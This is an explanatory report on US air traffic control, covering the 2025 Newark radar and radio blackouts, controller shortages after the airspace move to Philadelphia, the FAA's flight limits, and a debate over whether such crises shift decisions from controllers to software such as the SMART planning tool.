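# Controller shortages, the 2025 Newark outages and the pressure to automate air traffic control

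## Who decides what in American air traffic control

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding and keeps traffic moving in order, from the taxiway at one airport to the runway at another. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an agency of the Department of Transportation, runs it in the United States. More than 13,000 FAA controllers direct over 80,000 flights a day, according to *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They work in 313 facilities, which GAO sorts into airport towers, approach control facilities and en route centers. A national Command Center in Virginia sits above these facilities. Its staff don't speak to pilots, but they have considerable influence over when flights leave.

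The people in these places make quite different decisions, some within seconds and some over hours. We have to consider each decision separately when asking whether software is taking it over.

### One flight to Newark

When an airliner flies from Chicago to Newark, New Jersey, its first controllers sit in the glass cab of the Chicago airport tower and work by eye. One directs the aircraft along the taxiways, and another decides when it may enter the runway and take off.

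Soon after takeoff, the tower hands the flight to an approach control facility, or TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control). Controllers there work in a dark room, using radar to guide aircraft arriving at and leaving a region's airports. They choose the headings and altitudes that take each departure past the incoming aircraft. They don't need to see a runway, and GAO counts 25 of the FAA's 146 TRACONs as separate from any tower.

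As the flight climbs away, one of 21 en route centers takes control of it. Each center divides its airspace into sectors, and each sector's controllers decide which altitudes and route changes to allow the aircraft inside it. A flight may cross several centers. Near the destination, the sequence reverses, and control passes from the center to approach control and then to the tower.

Newark's approach control is in Philadelphia. Until July 2024, New York approach control, at Westbury on Long Island, handled Newark as well as Kennedy and LaGuardia, which it still handles. The FAA then transferred a dozen controllers and the Newark airspace, including the airspace for Teterboro and three smaller airports nearby, according to AIN's *Newark ATC Control To Switch to Philadelphia Tracon* (2024). Controllers in Area C, the Philadelphia unit that took over, accept the Chicago flight from the center,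 place it in the line of arrivals and turn it onto its final approach. Newark tower then clears it to land.

The Command Center may have affected this trip before the engines started. Its staff watch weather, closed runways and broken equipment across the country, and judge when an airport or a stretch of airspace will have more traffic than it can handle. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control System Command Center (ATCSCC)* lists the measures they can use, from rerouting flights to holding them on the ground. Centers and the larger terminal facilities also have their own traffic managers. The FAA's *Section 2. Organizational Responsibilities* gives the Command Center final approval of any measure that affects more than one facility, but lets local traffic managers adjust the flow inside their own. They can, for instance, require a fixed number of miles between successive aircraft passing from one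 sector to the next. New York approach control deals with three en route centers, so its traffic managers go directly to the Command Center, while most TRACONs go through a single center.

### Separation and traffic flow management

That journey involves two kinds of decision. One concerns separation, which means keeping each aircraft at least a set distance or height from every other. The FAA names preventing collisions as the primary purpose of the whole system in *ATC Service*, a notice that amends the controllers' rulebook (Order JO 7110.65).

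The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* requires en route controllers to keep aircraft 5 miles apart below 60,000 feet and 10 miles apart above that. It allows 3 miles at lower altitudes where surveillance is good enough, and 3 miles is also common around airports. Alternatively, two aircraft may cross one above the other with 1,000 feet between them, the usual vertical minimum in Flying's *Separation Standards*. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each close 5 nautical miles in under 20 seconds, so a controller has to see the problem and speak to the pilots well before the distance is gone.

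Traffic flow management is the work of deciding, minutes or hours in advance, how many flights may use an airport or a piece of airspace, when, and by which route. *Traffic Flow Management*, a guide from the private pilots' association AOPA, describes the aim as balancing demand with capacity so that too many airplanes do not end up in one place at once.

The ground delay program shows how this works. When storms cut the number of aircraft Newark can land in an hour, the Command Center can open a program that gives each inbound flight an arrival slot. The FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* explains that a flight's departure time is its arrival slot minus the estimated time en route. If the Chicago flight has a slot at 6:00 p.m. Eastern time and needs an hour and 50 minutes in the air, it should take off at 4:10 p.m. Eastern. The passengers wait at the gate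 in Chicago instead of circling over New Jersey.

A ground stop holds flights bound for an airport at their points of departure, usually with little or no warning, and overrides every other flow measure. None of these flights may leave without the approval of whoever ordered the stop. Because ground stops are so restrictive, the FAA requires its staff to consider alternatives first.

A bad flow decision mostly causes delays, whereas a bad separation decision can kill people within a minute. Traffic managers set how many aircraft arrive in a controller's sector, and therefore how hard it is to keep them apart. When equipment fails or staff are short, the FAA also uses flow management to reduce traffic to what the remaining staff can handle.

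### What a controller needs in order to see and speak

Controllers in a radar room cannot see the aircraft directly, so they depend on a chain of equipment for what they know about the traffic. Each link in that chain can fail separately.

The process starts with position reports. An airport surveillance radar, the spinning dish on the airfield, sends out pulses and times their return. Long-range radars cover the airspace between airports. With a newer system, Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), an aircraft works out its own position from satellites and transmits it.

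In approach control facilities, a computer system called STARS (Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System) then combines these reports into one moving symbol for each aircraft, with a block of text beside it giving details such as altitude. Philadelphia's tower was the first in the country to adopt STARS, in 2002, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the system can handle up to 1,350 aircraft at a time. The en route centers use a different system, ERAM (En Route Automation Modernization).

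Telecommunications lines connect the radar, the computer and the screen. When the Newark controllers moved to Philadelphia, their STARS computer stayed on Long Island. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, it went on collecting the radar data, and a telecommunications line carried the resulting picture 130 miles to the new room. The FAA told the outlet that more than 400 facilities use remote feeds, but the outlet's sources said few use one for a TRACON's primary radar picture. In September 2024, delays on the line from Long Island alone caused at least three radar failures at the Newark sector in one day.

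The last link is the radio, which also depends on lines because the antenna is often far from the controller. An older FAA handbook, hosted by the pilots' supplier Aircraft Spruce, describes microwave links and telephone lines that connect the en route centers to their radar and radio sites. If radar data and voice share a path, one fault can cut off both the controller's radar display and radio.

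### What software already does

Controllers have used software for decades, and it does more than display aircraft positions. Conflict alert warns a controller when two tracked aircraft are getting too close. A conflict probe predicts conflicts further ahead. *Section 1. ERAM*, from the controllers' rulebook, describes how the probe works. It uses each flight's current plan, the forecast winds, the performance of the aircraft type and the latest track to predict each aircraft's path, then checks the paths against one another and against restricted airspace. Controllers can also use it for trial planning, or testing a change of route or altitude before offering it to the pilot.

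Other tools help with sequencing. Under what the FAA calls time-based management, aircraft heading to a busy airport receive times for crossing particular points along the way, so that they arrive in a workable order and at workable intervals. Controllers still have to turn those times into speeds or headings that suit the surrounding traffic.

The controller issues the clearance, the permission or instruction that a pilot acts on. Under the FAA's *Section 13. Automation- En Route*, a controller who sees a conflict alert must evaluate the reason for it without delay and take appropriate action. The controller may also suppress the alert for a particular pair of aircraft. A separate rule says controllers must warn a pilot when, in their judgment, the aircraft is dangerously close to terrain or to another aircraft. An automated alert is one of several ways they may learn of the danger. These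 rules establish who is responsible for the decision, but they don't show how often busy controllers disagree with the automation in practice.

### When has authority moved?

"Automation" covers everything from a warning light to a pilotless airliner, so it helps to have a scale. What matters here is decision authority, the power to make a choice that takes effect unless someone else overrules it. Four steps are enough:

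- Software informs. Conflict alert flags two aircraft, and the controller decides whether the danger is real and what to do about it.
- Software recommends. It proposes a particular course of action, which a person accepts or rejects. SMART, the AI planning tool for traffic managers that the FAA put on trial in September 2026, belongs here by its maker's account: in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, the head of the company building it describes the human operator as "the decider".
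- Software acts unless stopped. The departure times in a ground delay program come close. Once the program is running, each flight's time follows from a calculation and stands unless someone changes it.
- Software acts alone. A program would pick a new heading for an airliner and send it to the cockpit, with no person in a position to step in. This example is imaginary. Conflict alert, the conflict probe and time-based management all stop well short of it.

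The third example fits only loosely, because people decide whether to open a ground delay program and can revise or cancel it. But nobody has to decide separately to hold the Chicago flight at the gate for 40 minutes. The example comes from flow management because a poor result there usually means a late arrival, and there is time to correct it.

A scale describes a tool's current position, but showing that a crisis has moved authority from people to software requires a fairly strict test. Authority has shifted only if a choice that a person once made now takes effect without a person's involvement, or if people can no longer realistically refuse the software's advice.

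The first half of the test excludes much of what is called automation. New radars, fiber optic cable and sharper screens may completely change a controller's working day without transferring any decision. Moving a decision from one group of people to another does not count either. The Newark move shifted authority over some very crowded airspace from Long Island to Philadelphia, and a ground stop takes the choice of when to depart away from airlines and local towers, but in both cases people still make the decisions.

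Controllers decide which aircraft turn, climb or wait, but they depend on the computer to know where the aircraft are. They have no practical way to recompute the positions that STARS displays, which is a serious problem when the display fails. Counting this dependence as authority would mean that machines took over air traffic control when radar was introduced.

The second half of the test is needed because a tool can be advisory in every official document and still decide the outcome, if the person using it has no real chance to reject its advice. A controller separating aircraft would have too little time, since advice that arrives ten seconds before a loss of separation leaves little room to consider an alternative. A traffic manager has longer, but may be unable to check by hand a plan that covers hundreds of flights, and may be held responsible for the delays if he or she rejects it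 and turns out to be wrong. Evidence of whether people can reject the advice has to come from practice, including how often they do so, whether they have another source of information to check it against, and whether they keep the skill to work without it.

The FAA has fewer fully certified controllers than the target in its *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*. In the spring of 2025, the controllers handling Newark twice lost radar and radio for about 90 seconds, according to Flying's *Newark Airport Suffers Another 90-Second Radar Outage*. The government has since begun to rebuild the whole system. It is unclear whether these problems will lead the FAA to let software make more decisions or to rely more on its people.

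## What failed at Newark in 2025, and what was done about it

### Why the FAA moved the airspace

The FAA moved control of Newark's airspace to Philadelphia because it could not find enough controllers on Long Island. New York approach control had missed its staffing goals for years, and too few of its trainees qualified. The FAA (2025) named both problems as contributing factors in a statement after the blackouts. Newsday reported that the agency had also argued that controllers could live more cheaply around Philadelphia.

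New recruits might well prefer Philadelphia, but the people who already knew the Newark airspace lived on Long Island, and they were needed to work the traffic while the recruits trained. In May 2023, after employees and their families protested, the FAA had already withdrawn one order that would have sent 30 controllers from Westbury to Philadelphia, according to News 12's *FAA rescinds order that would have transferred 30 air traffic controllers* (2023).

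In 2024 the agency went ahead with a smaller group, telling 17 controllers to relocate in late July and offering a $100,000 package. One of them, almost 15 years into his career, told Newsday he could not move because his wife taught at a local school and his six-year-old daughter received disability services. Joe Segretto, who spoke for the controllers at the New York facility, said the FAA was making them choose between leaving their families and resigning. In a letter published by Rep. Suozzi's office, Long Island congressmen warned that the reassignments would jeopardize existing staffing levels.

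The Department of Transportation's inspector general, an internal watchdog, later audited the move. According to *Transportation Department watchdog cites failures in Long Island air traffic controller transfers* (Brodsky, 2026), seven controllers volunteered, the FAA sent forced reassignment notices to 17 others, and 12 eventually transferred.

The FAA's own figures suggest that the move was larger and more temporary. In June 2025 the Philadelphia unit that handles Newark, Area C, had 24 certified professional controllers, who are qualified to work every position in their area unsupervised. Sixteen of them were due back at New York approach control by the end of July 2026, according to the FAA's *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport, Order Establishing Targeted Scheduling Limits* (2025). The audit's figure was 12, perhaps because the two counts treat temporary assignments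 differently. The FAA had to train replacements for the 16, two thirds of Area C's certified staff, before they were due to return.

### One line failed and its backup did not take over

The controllers moved, but their STARS computer stayed on Long Island and sent them its radar picture over a telecommunications line. If that line failed, the radar and STARS would keep tracking aircraft, but the controllers would not see the picture.

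A backup line existed, but it could help only if the system detected the break and switched over quickly. An aircraft flying at 240 knots covers 6 nautical miles in 90 seconds, twice the 3-mile separation common around airports.

On 28 April 2025, controllers lost radar and radio for 90 seconds when the primary line failed and the second line "did not kick in", as Franklin McIntosh, a senior official in the FAA's air traffic branch, told a Senate panel. His testimony, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage* (2025), is the clearest official account of how the line failure led to the outage. AIN (2025) attributes the outage to a burnt copper wire. The two accounts could both be correct if the burnt wire caused the primary line to fail and the outage followed because the second line did not take over.

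The second blackout, at around 3:55 a.m. on 9 May, also lasted about 90 seconds and affected both communications and the radar display. AIN reports that the primary and redundant equipment both failed again.

Two smaller faults followed. On 11 May another telecommunications problem led the FAA to slow Newark traffic briefly while it checked that the backups were working as designed. The screens stayed on this time. According to WHYY's *Air traffic control system must be improved to prevent problems like Newark*, a software upgrade at the facility after 9 May helped prevent a repeat. If so, part of the weakness probably lay in how the system switched between lines, and new cable alone would not have fixed it. On 19 May Area C lost its radio frequencies for about two seconds, but the FAA said all aircraft remained safely separated.

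The FAA had plenty of warning. Less than eight months before the first blackout, delays on the line from Long Island had caused several radar failures in a single day. The agency told The Air Current afterwards that it would eliminate the remote connection by moving Area C onto Philadelphia's own STARS system, but the connection was still in use in April 2025. Two people familiar with the matter told the outlet that the agency internally estimated the full migration would take at least five years.

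The evidence of controllers' complaints in the meantime is less certain. One Area C controller, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, told NPR (2025) that earlier outages had shown the equipment to be unreliable and that controllers had asked the FAA to reduce the number of aircraft in their airspace. FLYING's *Duffy Requests Audit of FAA Handling of Newark Airspace* supports part of this account, citing New York Times reporting that controllers had raised equipment problems for years. The FAA itself also spoke of "multiple recent outages" a week after the first blackout. The anonymous controller is the only source for the request for fewer aircraft.

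### The screens came back before the staff did

On the day of the first blackout, the FAA announced that it had resolved the telecommunications and equipment problems at Philadelphia, but that the facility now had staffing issues. A week later it explained that some controllers who worked Newark traffic had taken time off to recover from the stress of the outages, and that it could not quickly replace them because the work is so specialized.

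In mid-May, the FAA counted 22 fully certified controllers and five fully certified supervisors in Area C. They had to cover the area's shifts all week, so a handful on leave left a noticeable gap in the schedule. Michigan Public (2025) reported that as few as three controllers were working one evening that month, against a reported target of 14.

The FAA disputed that such an evening was unsafe. It said that it sets its staffing goals with the controllers' union assuming full staffing, that it had missed the goal for this area for years, and that it slows the flow of aircraft when a shift is short. Slightly more people could work than were fully certified. Another 21 controllers and supervisors were in training, and ten of them were already certified on at least one position, which they could work without an instructor.

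Still, three controllers against 14 is a very thin shift, and the FAA concedes in its answer that Newark could not handle its normal traffic with so few. A 90-second fault had taken experienced controllers off the schedule for much longer, and repairing the wiring would not bring them back sooner.

### Fewer flights an hour

The FAA first responded by slowing arrivals and departures day by day. This kept the workload down, but airlines were still selling tickets for flights that the airport could not handle on time, so the agency turned to the airlines' schedules.

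The FAA does not hand out takeoff and landing slots at Newark, which is unusual for such a busy airport. It sets a target for scheduled flights, normally 77 an hour, and relies on airlines to agree to it. From 14 to 16 May 2025, the FAA met seven airlines one at a time to negotiate cuts, while Justice Department antitrust staff monitored the talks. On 20 May it issued an interim order limiting flights, which it confirmed in June. It has since extended the limits twice.

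| Period | Scheduled flights an hour | Certified controllers in Area C, against target |
|---|---|---|
| Normal target | 77 | – |
| Summer 2025, during runway work | 56 | 24 of 38 |
| Summer 2025, at other times | 68 | 24 of 38 |
| 26 October 2025 to 24 October 2026 | 72 | 22 of 46 |
| 25 October 2026 to 30 October 2027 | 72 | 28 of 46 |

Each reduced limit is half arrivals and half departures. The FAA gave the staffing figures when it issued or extended the order. The lower summer limit also applied on weekends from September to December 2025, when runway work resumed.

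The FAA initially attributed the limits to runway construction, staffing and equipment outages. The runway reopened on 2 June, 13 days early, although it still needed check flights before aircraft could use it on instruments. New cables went into service in July. But when the FAA extended the limits in September, it found in *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport* (2025) that staffing had not materially changed since May, and said it needed more time to bring in and train controllers. AVweb's *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief* also attributes the latest extension to controller shortages. The Department of Transportation confirms that this extension runs to 30 October 2027.

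Between June and September 2025, Area C's staffing fell from 63% of its target to 48%. The area lost two certified controllers, and the FAA raised its target from 38 to 46, though the target for the whole Philadelphia facility stayed at 114. Against the old target, the remaining 22 controllers would have been 58%, so about two thirds of the fall came from the change of target. Area C later gained six controllers, bringing it to 28, but the facility as a whole fell from 82 certified controllers to 74.

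NJBIZ reports that United Airlines, Newark's biggest carrier, had its best operational summer at the airport in 2025, with on-time performance similar to that at Kennedy and LaGuardia. The outlet credits the limits, the technology upgrades and the push to add controllers, but nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Even with the limits in force, the FAA put on-time arrivals at Newark at 75% by the time of the 2026 extension.

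The limits also hurt some airlines more than others. United holds between 65% and 70% of Newark's operations, according to the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power. The group asked the FAA not to let the cuts fall disproportionately on low-fare rivals. Spirit Airlines wanted no single carrier to hold more than half of the peak-hour slots, and United asked for permanent slot controls. The FAA ruled these larger requests out of scope.

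Officials and airlines met to set the number of flights at Newark, and the resulting limits prevented airlines from running a fuller schedule. These decisions stayed under human authority, and none passed to software. The FAA reduced traffic to what its existing controllers could handle.

### New cables, and another failure

Under its May 2025 repair plan, the FAA would add three high-capacity lines between Long Island and Philadelphia, replace copper with fiber optic cable, and install a temporary backup. It would also give Philadelphia its own STARS hub so that radar data no longer had to come from Long Island.

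Verizon laid the new fiber-optic cable in about a month, and the FAA tested it for another month before switching to it on 3 July. The fiber follows two separate paths so that equipment will keep working if one fails, according to the Department of Transportation's *Secretary Duffy Announces Completion of Another Major Milestone for Operations at Newark* (2025). The FAA also set up a temporary satellite link and kept it in place after the fiber opened. Some copper remained on the lines between New York and Newark airport itself, and WHYY reported that the FAA planned to improve those lines next.

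The STARS hub was the more fundamental repair, because with a local computer the radar picture would no longer depend on the long line. In July 2025 the FAA aimed to finish the hub by the end of that summer. That was ambitious compared with the estimate of at least five years that The Air Current's sources had described, though a separate hub for Newark may be a smaller job than merging its data into Philadelphia's existing system.

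On 21 September 2026 the Philadelphia facility failed again. A primary circuit went down, and the backup was unavailable because an Amtrak crew had accidentally cut the fiber line. The FAA ordered ground stops at Newark, Kennedy, Teterboro, LaGuardia and Philadelphia (Prussin and Soisson, *All ground stops lifted at EWR, JFK, TEB, LGA and PHL*, 2026). It lifted all five by that evening, but delays continued. Technicians repaired the data lines, and flights were running the next morning with some delays and cancellations (ABC News, *New York airport operations resume after disruptions across US Northeast*, 2026).

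Reports differ on how many flights were disrupted. *Air traffic control calamity disrupts hundreds of U.S. flights* (PBS News, 2026) puts the number in the hundreds, while *Outdated FAA systems blamed for flight disruptions as officials seek $30B modernization* (Williams, 2026) reports thousands of delayed or canceled flights across the Northeast.

As in April 2025, the first connection was down and the second was unavailable. This time the backup line had been physically cut, whereas in April 2025 it existed but did not take over. Two lines protect a facility against a single break only while both are intact, so once a work crew cuts one, the facility depends on the other until technicians finish the repair. Better switching software would not have helped in September 2026 because there was no working backup line to switch to.

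Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy used the failure to press Congress for another $20 billion for the national rebuild. Age is a reasonable explanation for the burnt copper but a weaker one for the cut cable, because a crew can dig through new fiber as easily as old. A third independent route or a quicker repair would have helped.

New equipment can also introduce faults. On 13 November 2026 the FAA halted departures nationwide for about four hours after work on a router in Arkansas flooded the agency's network with messages. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fiber, while Duffy called it the vendor's error, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

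### What the inspector general found

Duffy himself had asked for the audit of the Newark move. In July 2025 the inspector general's office announced that it would examine the move's effects on backup systems, staffing, training and resilience, Shepardson reported for Reuters. It would also assess how the FAA had planned the move and judged its risks, according to AVweb's *Outage Outrage Leads To DOT Audit Of FAA’s Handling Of Newark Airport*. Newsday reported the results on 3 December 2026.

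The inspector general concluded that the FAA had no clear plan to give Philadelphia enough controllers. He also found that the incentives drew too few volunteers, that the agency told its staff and others very little about the project, and that the schedule alternated between delays and rushed deadlines. By October 2025, six of the 12 transferred controllers had retired or left Philadelphia, despite further incentives to stay. Capital costs came to nearly $40 million, and the inspector general expected personnel costs to pass $30 million.

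Brodsky also reports the audit's finding that Philadelphia is now nearly 50% below its staffing targets. That is a larger shortfall than the FAA gave in the 2026 extension, which was 39% for Area C and 35% for the whole facility. The audit may have used an older count, since Area C was 52% below target in September 2025. Or staffing may have dropped again after the extension, because 14 of Area C's controllers were due to return to New York by the end of July 2026. The shortage is serious on any of these figures, and the inspector general links it directly to the limits on Newark's flights.

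The transfers made the shortage at Westbury worse, as the congressmen had warned, and the facility still struggled after six of the transferred controllers came back. A spokesman for the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said that moving airspace and employees around does not solve the wider shortage. The union had opposed the transfers from the start, so it has an interest in saying so, but the figures from both facilities support the claim.

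The audit is much less conclusive about the blackouts, and the inspector general drew no clear link between them and the transfers. Telecommunications outages at Philadelphia rose by 28% after the relocation, but that percentage is hard to interpret without the number of outages, which could have gone from 25 to 32 or from 250 to 320. Philadelphia had also taken on a busy new area with its own circuits, so one would expect more outages there even if each line were as reliable as before.

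Moving 12 controllers to Philadelphia made the April blackout possible in one sense. The radar picture was crossing 130 miles to Philadelphia only because they now worked there, and they lost it when that connection failed. But the move did not cause the copper wire to burn or keep the backup line from taking over. The same controllers might also have had trouble that year at Westbury, where they would have depended on other lines and other aging equipment.

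Critics say the FAA should have seen the danger. CNN published an article on 9 May 2025 about an internal FAA report on the risk of a data outage. In the article, according to the Office of Rep. Gillen, a former inspector general of the department accused the agency of "downplaying" the risk of the move, and a former controller who now teaches aviation said its estimate of the likelihood of an outage was out of step with operational reality. Both critics are informed outsiders. The strongest evidence for their view is the series of radar failures in September 2024, within weeks of the move, which showed that the line could fail in practice.

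Duffy has said that the Biden administration "bungled" the relocation and failed to fix the technical problems that appeared that fall. The first claim is close to what the inspector general found about staffing. The second is fair in that controllers were still relying on the remote connection the following April, but it would be too strong to say that the FAA did nothing, because it had announced software changes to remove that connection.

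Laura Gillen, a Democrat who represents part of Long Island in Congress, wants the FAA to bring the Newark controllers back to Westbury. The facility there has 129 certified controllers against a target of 226, and the FAA does not expect it to reach 70% of that target until after 2027.

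## Three views of what such crises do to human authority

After the 2025 blackouts, officials and airlines cut Newark's schedule to match the number of controllers available. People made that decision, but one airport is weak evidence of how repeated shortages and failures affect human authority over ten or twenty years.

On the drift view, shortages gradually shift decisions to software, until software that once advised controllers is controlling traffic. On the reliance view, failures make clear to everyone why the system needs trained controllers and manual fallback, the procedures people use to keep traffic safe when equipment fails, usually with far fewer aircraft. On the tools view, a crisis brings funding for new equipment and advisory software, and people continue to separate aircraft much as before.

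Few people hold only one of these views. The president of the controllers' union argues for both more people and better tools, sometimes in the same interview. Several of those involved are also telling Congress or the public what they want to happen, which isn't always what they expect.

### Shortages push decisions toward software

The drift view starts from the difficulty of staffing a particular facility. The FAA found too few controllers on Long Island willing to move to Philadelphia, whereas it can install software without asking families to relocate. Once a program works in one facility, the agency can probably install it in the next for less than it costs to train and move people, so each new shortage makes the program more attractive.

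Visible failures add to the pressure. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Warnings had flashed on screens in the tower at least 20 seconds earlier, but the controllers' attempts to alert the aircraft did not prevent the crash. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* asks whether AI running alongside the controllers could have prevented it. Higgins (2025), in *Air traffic control isn't the place for AI, aviation CEO says*, reported that one idea circulating by that autumn was that controllers might rely on AI and eventually be replaced by it. President Trump went further on the day his administration announced the rebuild. Funk and Seewer (2025), in *Overhaul of the troubled US air traffic control system*, quote him as saying of the new equipment that "you wouldn't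 even have to have pilots", just after saying that you always need them. Such loose remarks don't commit the FAA to anything, but they show how quickly a plan to replace equipment can turn into talk of replacing people.

Few people in aviation openly call for software to take over separation. The clearest case since Newark is Amanda Simpson, a pilot and consultant who once headed research and technology at Airbus Americas. Writing in Aerospace America, she proposes that ATC should stand for "Automated Traffic Control". Aircraft would communicate directly with one another, and onboard electronics would keep them apart and in order, while people oversaw the general picture. She mentions the controller shortage, which had left her local airport without controllers for five days in a month, but her main reason is future traffic. She argues that air taxis and drones over cities will fly too close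 together and too fast for a person to be part of each decision.

On the four-step scale, this software acts alone or nearly alone, because a supervisor who is too slow to separate two aircraft is also too slow to overrule the program that does it.

Simpson is making a proposal, however, and her article gives two reasons not to read it as a forecast. She concedes that some of the necessary technology is not yet available, and she complains that Duffy's May 2025 plan does not go far enough. If she is right about the plan, the official program left out her idea even after a fatal midair collision and the first Newark blackout.

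Merging control facilities is a more familiar proposal. Reason Foundation's *Aviation Policy News*, a newsletter from a libertarian think tank, supports it because technology now lets controllers manage traffic "anywhere from anywhere". In a May 2025 article, Robert Poole, who writes on aviation for Reason, blamed FAA failures for the state of the system. Econlib's *Air Traffic Control: It's Management, Not Money* quotes Poole on how few certified controllers were working Newark's airspace. Mergers would change where controllers work, and perhaps how many the FAA needs, but would not by themselves transfer any decisions to software.

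Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, comes closer to the drift view but rejects its conclusion. In *We are desperately short of air traffic controllers*, published a month after the second blackout, Jacobson (2025) argued that adding staff to the existing model was not the solution and that the FAA should use more AI in its operations. He added that AI could not and should not replace controllers. Yet in an earlier article, quoted in The Week's *How AI can — and cannot — be used to help air traffic controllers*, he had suggested that if AI could safely manage 5% of controllers' activities, the same traffic might need fewer controllers.

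The two positions are consistent, because the FAA dismisses no controllers but hires fewer, on the assumption that the software will be available. The saving may be hard to achieve, since a radar position needs a controller whether software does 5% of the work or none of it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, 2025) makes the general form of the argument, about whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests partly because they cannot run without people. A state that depends on its taxpayers and soldiers, for example, has to keep them reasonably content. If AI does more of the work, people lose some of their hold over these institutions, even if no machine seizes power. Each step toward automation can look sensible to whoever takes it, and those who refuse may fall behind rivals who accept.

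Controllers have that kind of hold today, as the FAA found when some of Area C's staff took leave after the blackouts. A drift would weaken it gradually. The FAA might buy a planning tool to help short-handed traffic managers, who would find it reliable and stop checking it on ordinary days. The agency would then set its staffing on the assumption that the tool was working, and new managers would never learn to plan without it. Eventually someone who wanted to reject a plan would have neither the time nor the practice to make another, even though no official had decided to give up any authority and the manuals still described the tool as advice.

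Part of the general argument fits air traffic control poorly. *Gradual Disempowerment* relies heavily on rivalry, but the FAA has no rival in American airspace, and an airline that dislikes its service cannot buy aircraft separation from anyone else. The pressure to automate would have to come from airlines that want more flights and politicians who want fewer delays.

The HeraldNet opinion piece *Comment: We need more air traffic controllers; they need AI tools* warns the FAA against "paralyzed caution and overtesting". It accepts that safety comes first, but argues that the agency should be able to deploy AI sooner because it will only assist controllers. This reasoning is risky because if controllers nearly always follow a tool's advice, its errors will affect traffic almost as often as if the tool made the decisions. It therefore needs almost as much testing.

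### Failures make people harder to replace

Ross Sagun, a former pilot and controller with more than 50 years of flight experience, calls air traffic control "a human system". He told Eadicicco (2025), in *America is grappling with an air traffic controller shortage. Can AI help?*, that stress in the voice of a pilot or fellow controller is a key sign of trouble. A controller then calls for help, and colleagues come over to take charge. It is unclear whether AI could detect this stress. Sagun adds that a technology changing this fast would be hard to certify.

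Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Penn State whom The Week also quotes, gives a more exact reason. She says AI can perform only the functions its designers planned for, so it cannot modify a standard procedure when something odd happens. For example, if a pilot's instruments can't confirm that the landing gear is down, the pilot can fly low past the tower so that a controller can look. A designer could plan for this case by adding a camera, so Pritchett's argument depends on there always being another case that nobody thought of. That is plausible, though no one can prove it in advance.

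*Air traffic controllers say a push to modernize equipment won't fix deeper problems* (NPR, 2025) reports a more practical view from five current and former controllers, most of whom asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation from the FAA. Several welcomed new equipment, but all five said the agency was overlooking their quality of life. Controllers bid each fall for the following year's leave, in order of seniority, and a short-staffed facility may refuse later requests for a day off. A retired controller said people used sick leave for family time instead. According to the union, more than 41% of certified controllers worked ten-hour days, six days a week. Controllers' salary ranges dated from a 2016 contract.

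One controller, who handles high-altitude traffic in the Midwest, took some hope from the sudden public attention, but it faded when officials and union leaders settled on a plan focused on equipment and hiring. The controller found nothing in the plan that would help in the short or even medium term, and called this more demoralizing than silence.

These complaints show that a system can depend completely on its controllers and still treat them badly. Mandatory overtime keeps people making the decisions this year, but it makes the job harder to fill next year, which would worsen the shortage that the drift view starts from.

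The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), asks for more staff and new equipment together. Its president, Nick Daniels, said in Fox Business' *National ATC Association president underscores need for system modernization* that the outages around Newark showed the need for investment. He blamed stop-and-go funding, saying the FAA would introduce a new system but run out of money after installing only 10 to 30 units. He argued that a large sum all at once would let the agency fix its infrastructure and then hire the controllers to use it. He told NPR that hiring might end the shortage within four to five years.

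Daniels has tactical reasons for this emphasis. The administration was cutting staff across the federal government, and the union was looking for common ground with it. The union had not campaigned publicly for higher pay, which annoyed some members. But the agreement has limits. When the FAA lowered its staffing target in 2026, the union complained that the agency had left it out of the decision, according to Daleo's *ATCs Left Out of FAA Staffing Model Change, Union Says*.

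In these months, controllers were mostly judging AI without using it at work. NATCA (2025) reported in September that John Murdock, the union's national safety chair, had told a pilots' safety forum that controllers did not use AI in their daily operations. Higgins wrote a month later that most control towers already used AI to assist staff. Murdock is better placed to know, but the two may mean different things by "AI", since people also use the term for a lot of older software.

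Jacobson has a fair objection to the reliance view. More controllers at Newark would not have prevented the blackouts, because controllers cannot restore a failed telecommunications line. But his objection leaves open who keeps traffic safe during an outage and how many flights the airport can handle in the following months. Newark's capacity in those months depended heavily on how many certified controllers Area C had.

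### Crises buy tools and leave authority alone

The officials in charge of the rebuild say that new technology will not change controllers' authority. Travel Tomorrow reports that Duffy asked whether AI would replace a controller and manage the airspace, and answered "hell no". *Duffy: AI Will Assist, Not Replace, Air Traffic Controllers* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he described AI's arrival as "a slow roll into the airspace". He said it would supply information, such as possible routes around bad weather, and would not be "the most complicated AI".

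Duffy says he wants the tools because human beings make mistakes, and he concludes that controllers should have more help. The same premise could also support giving controllers less to decide. His assurance therefore rests more on policy than on his argument, and a later secretary could change that policy.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford is mostly concerned with planning. Michigan Public's *'We can do better,' FAA head says* (2026) reports that he described the agency's traffic management systems as "glorified calculators" at a meeting in April 2026. He and Duffy want a system that can organize thousands of daily flights to prevent conflicts and delays. In WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), Bedford says that the FAA should manage this itself instead of letting airlines "simply schedule however they want". That would transfer power from the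 airlines to the government. People would still hold that power unless the FAA's staff ended up approving whatever schedule the software produced.

Phillip Buckendorf, whose company Air Space Intelligence builds the planning tool SMART, takes the firmest position that humans will keep making the decisions. "The machine never makes a decision," he told KUNR. He said controllers will keep separating aircraft, while the tool lets traffic managers see four or five moves ahead, as in chess. The comparison somewhat weakens his point, because strong chess players have long deferred to chess programs.

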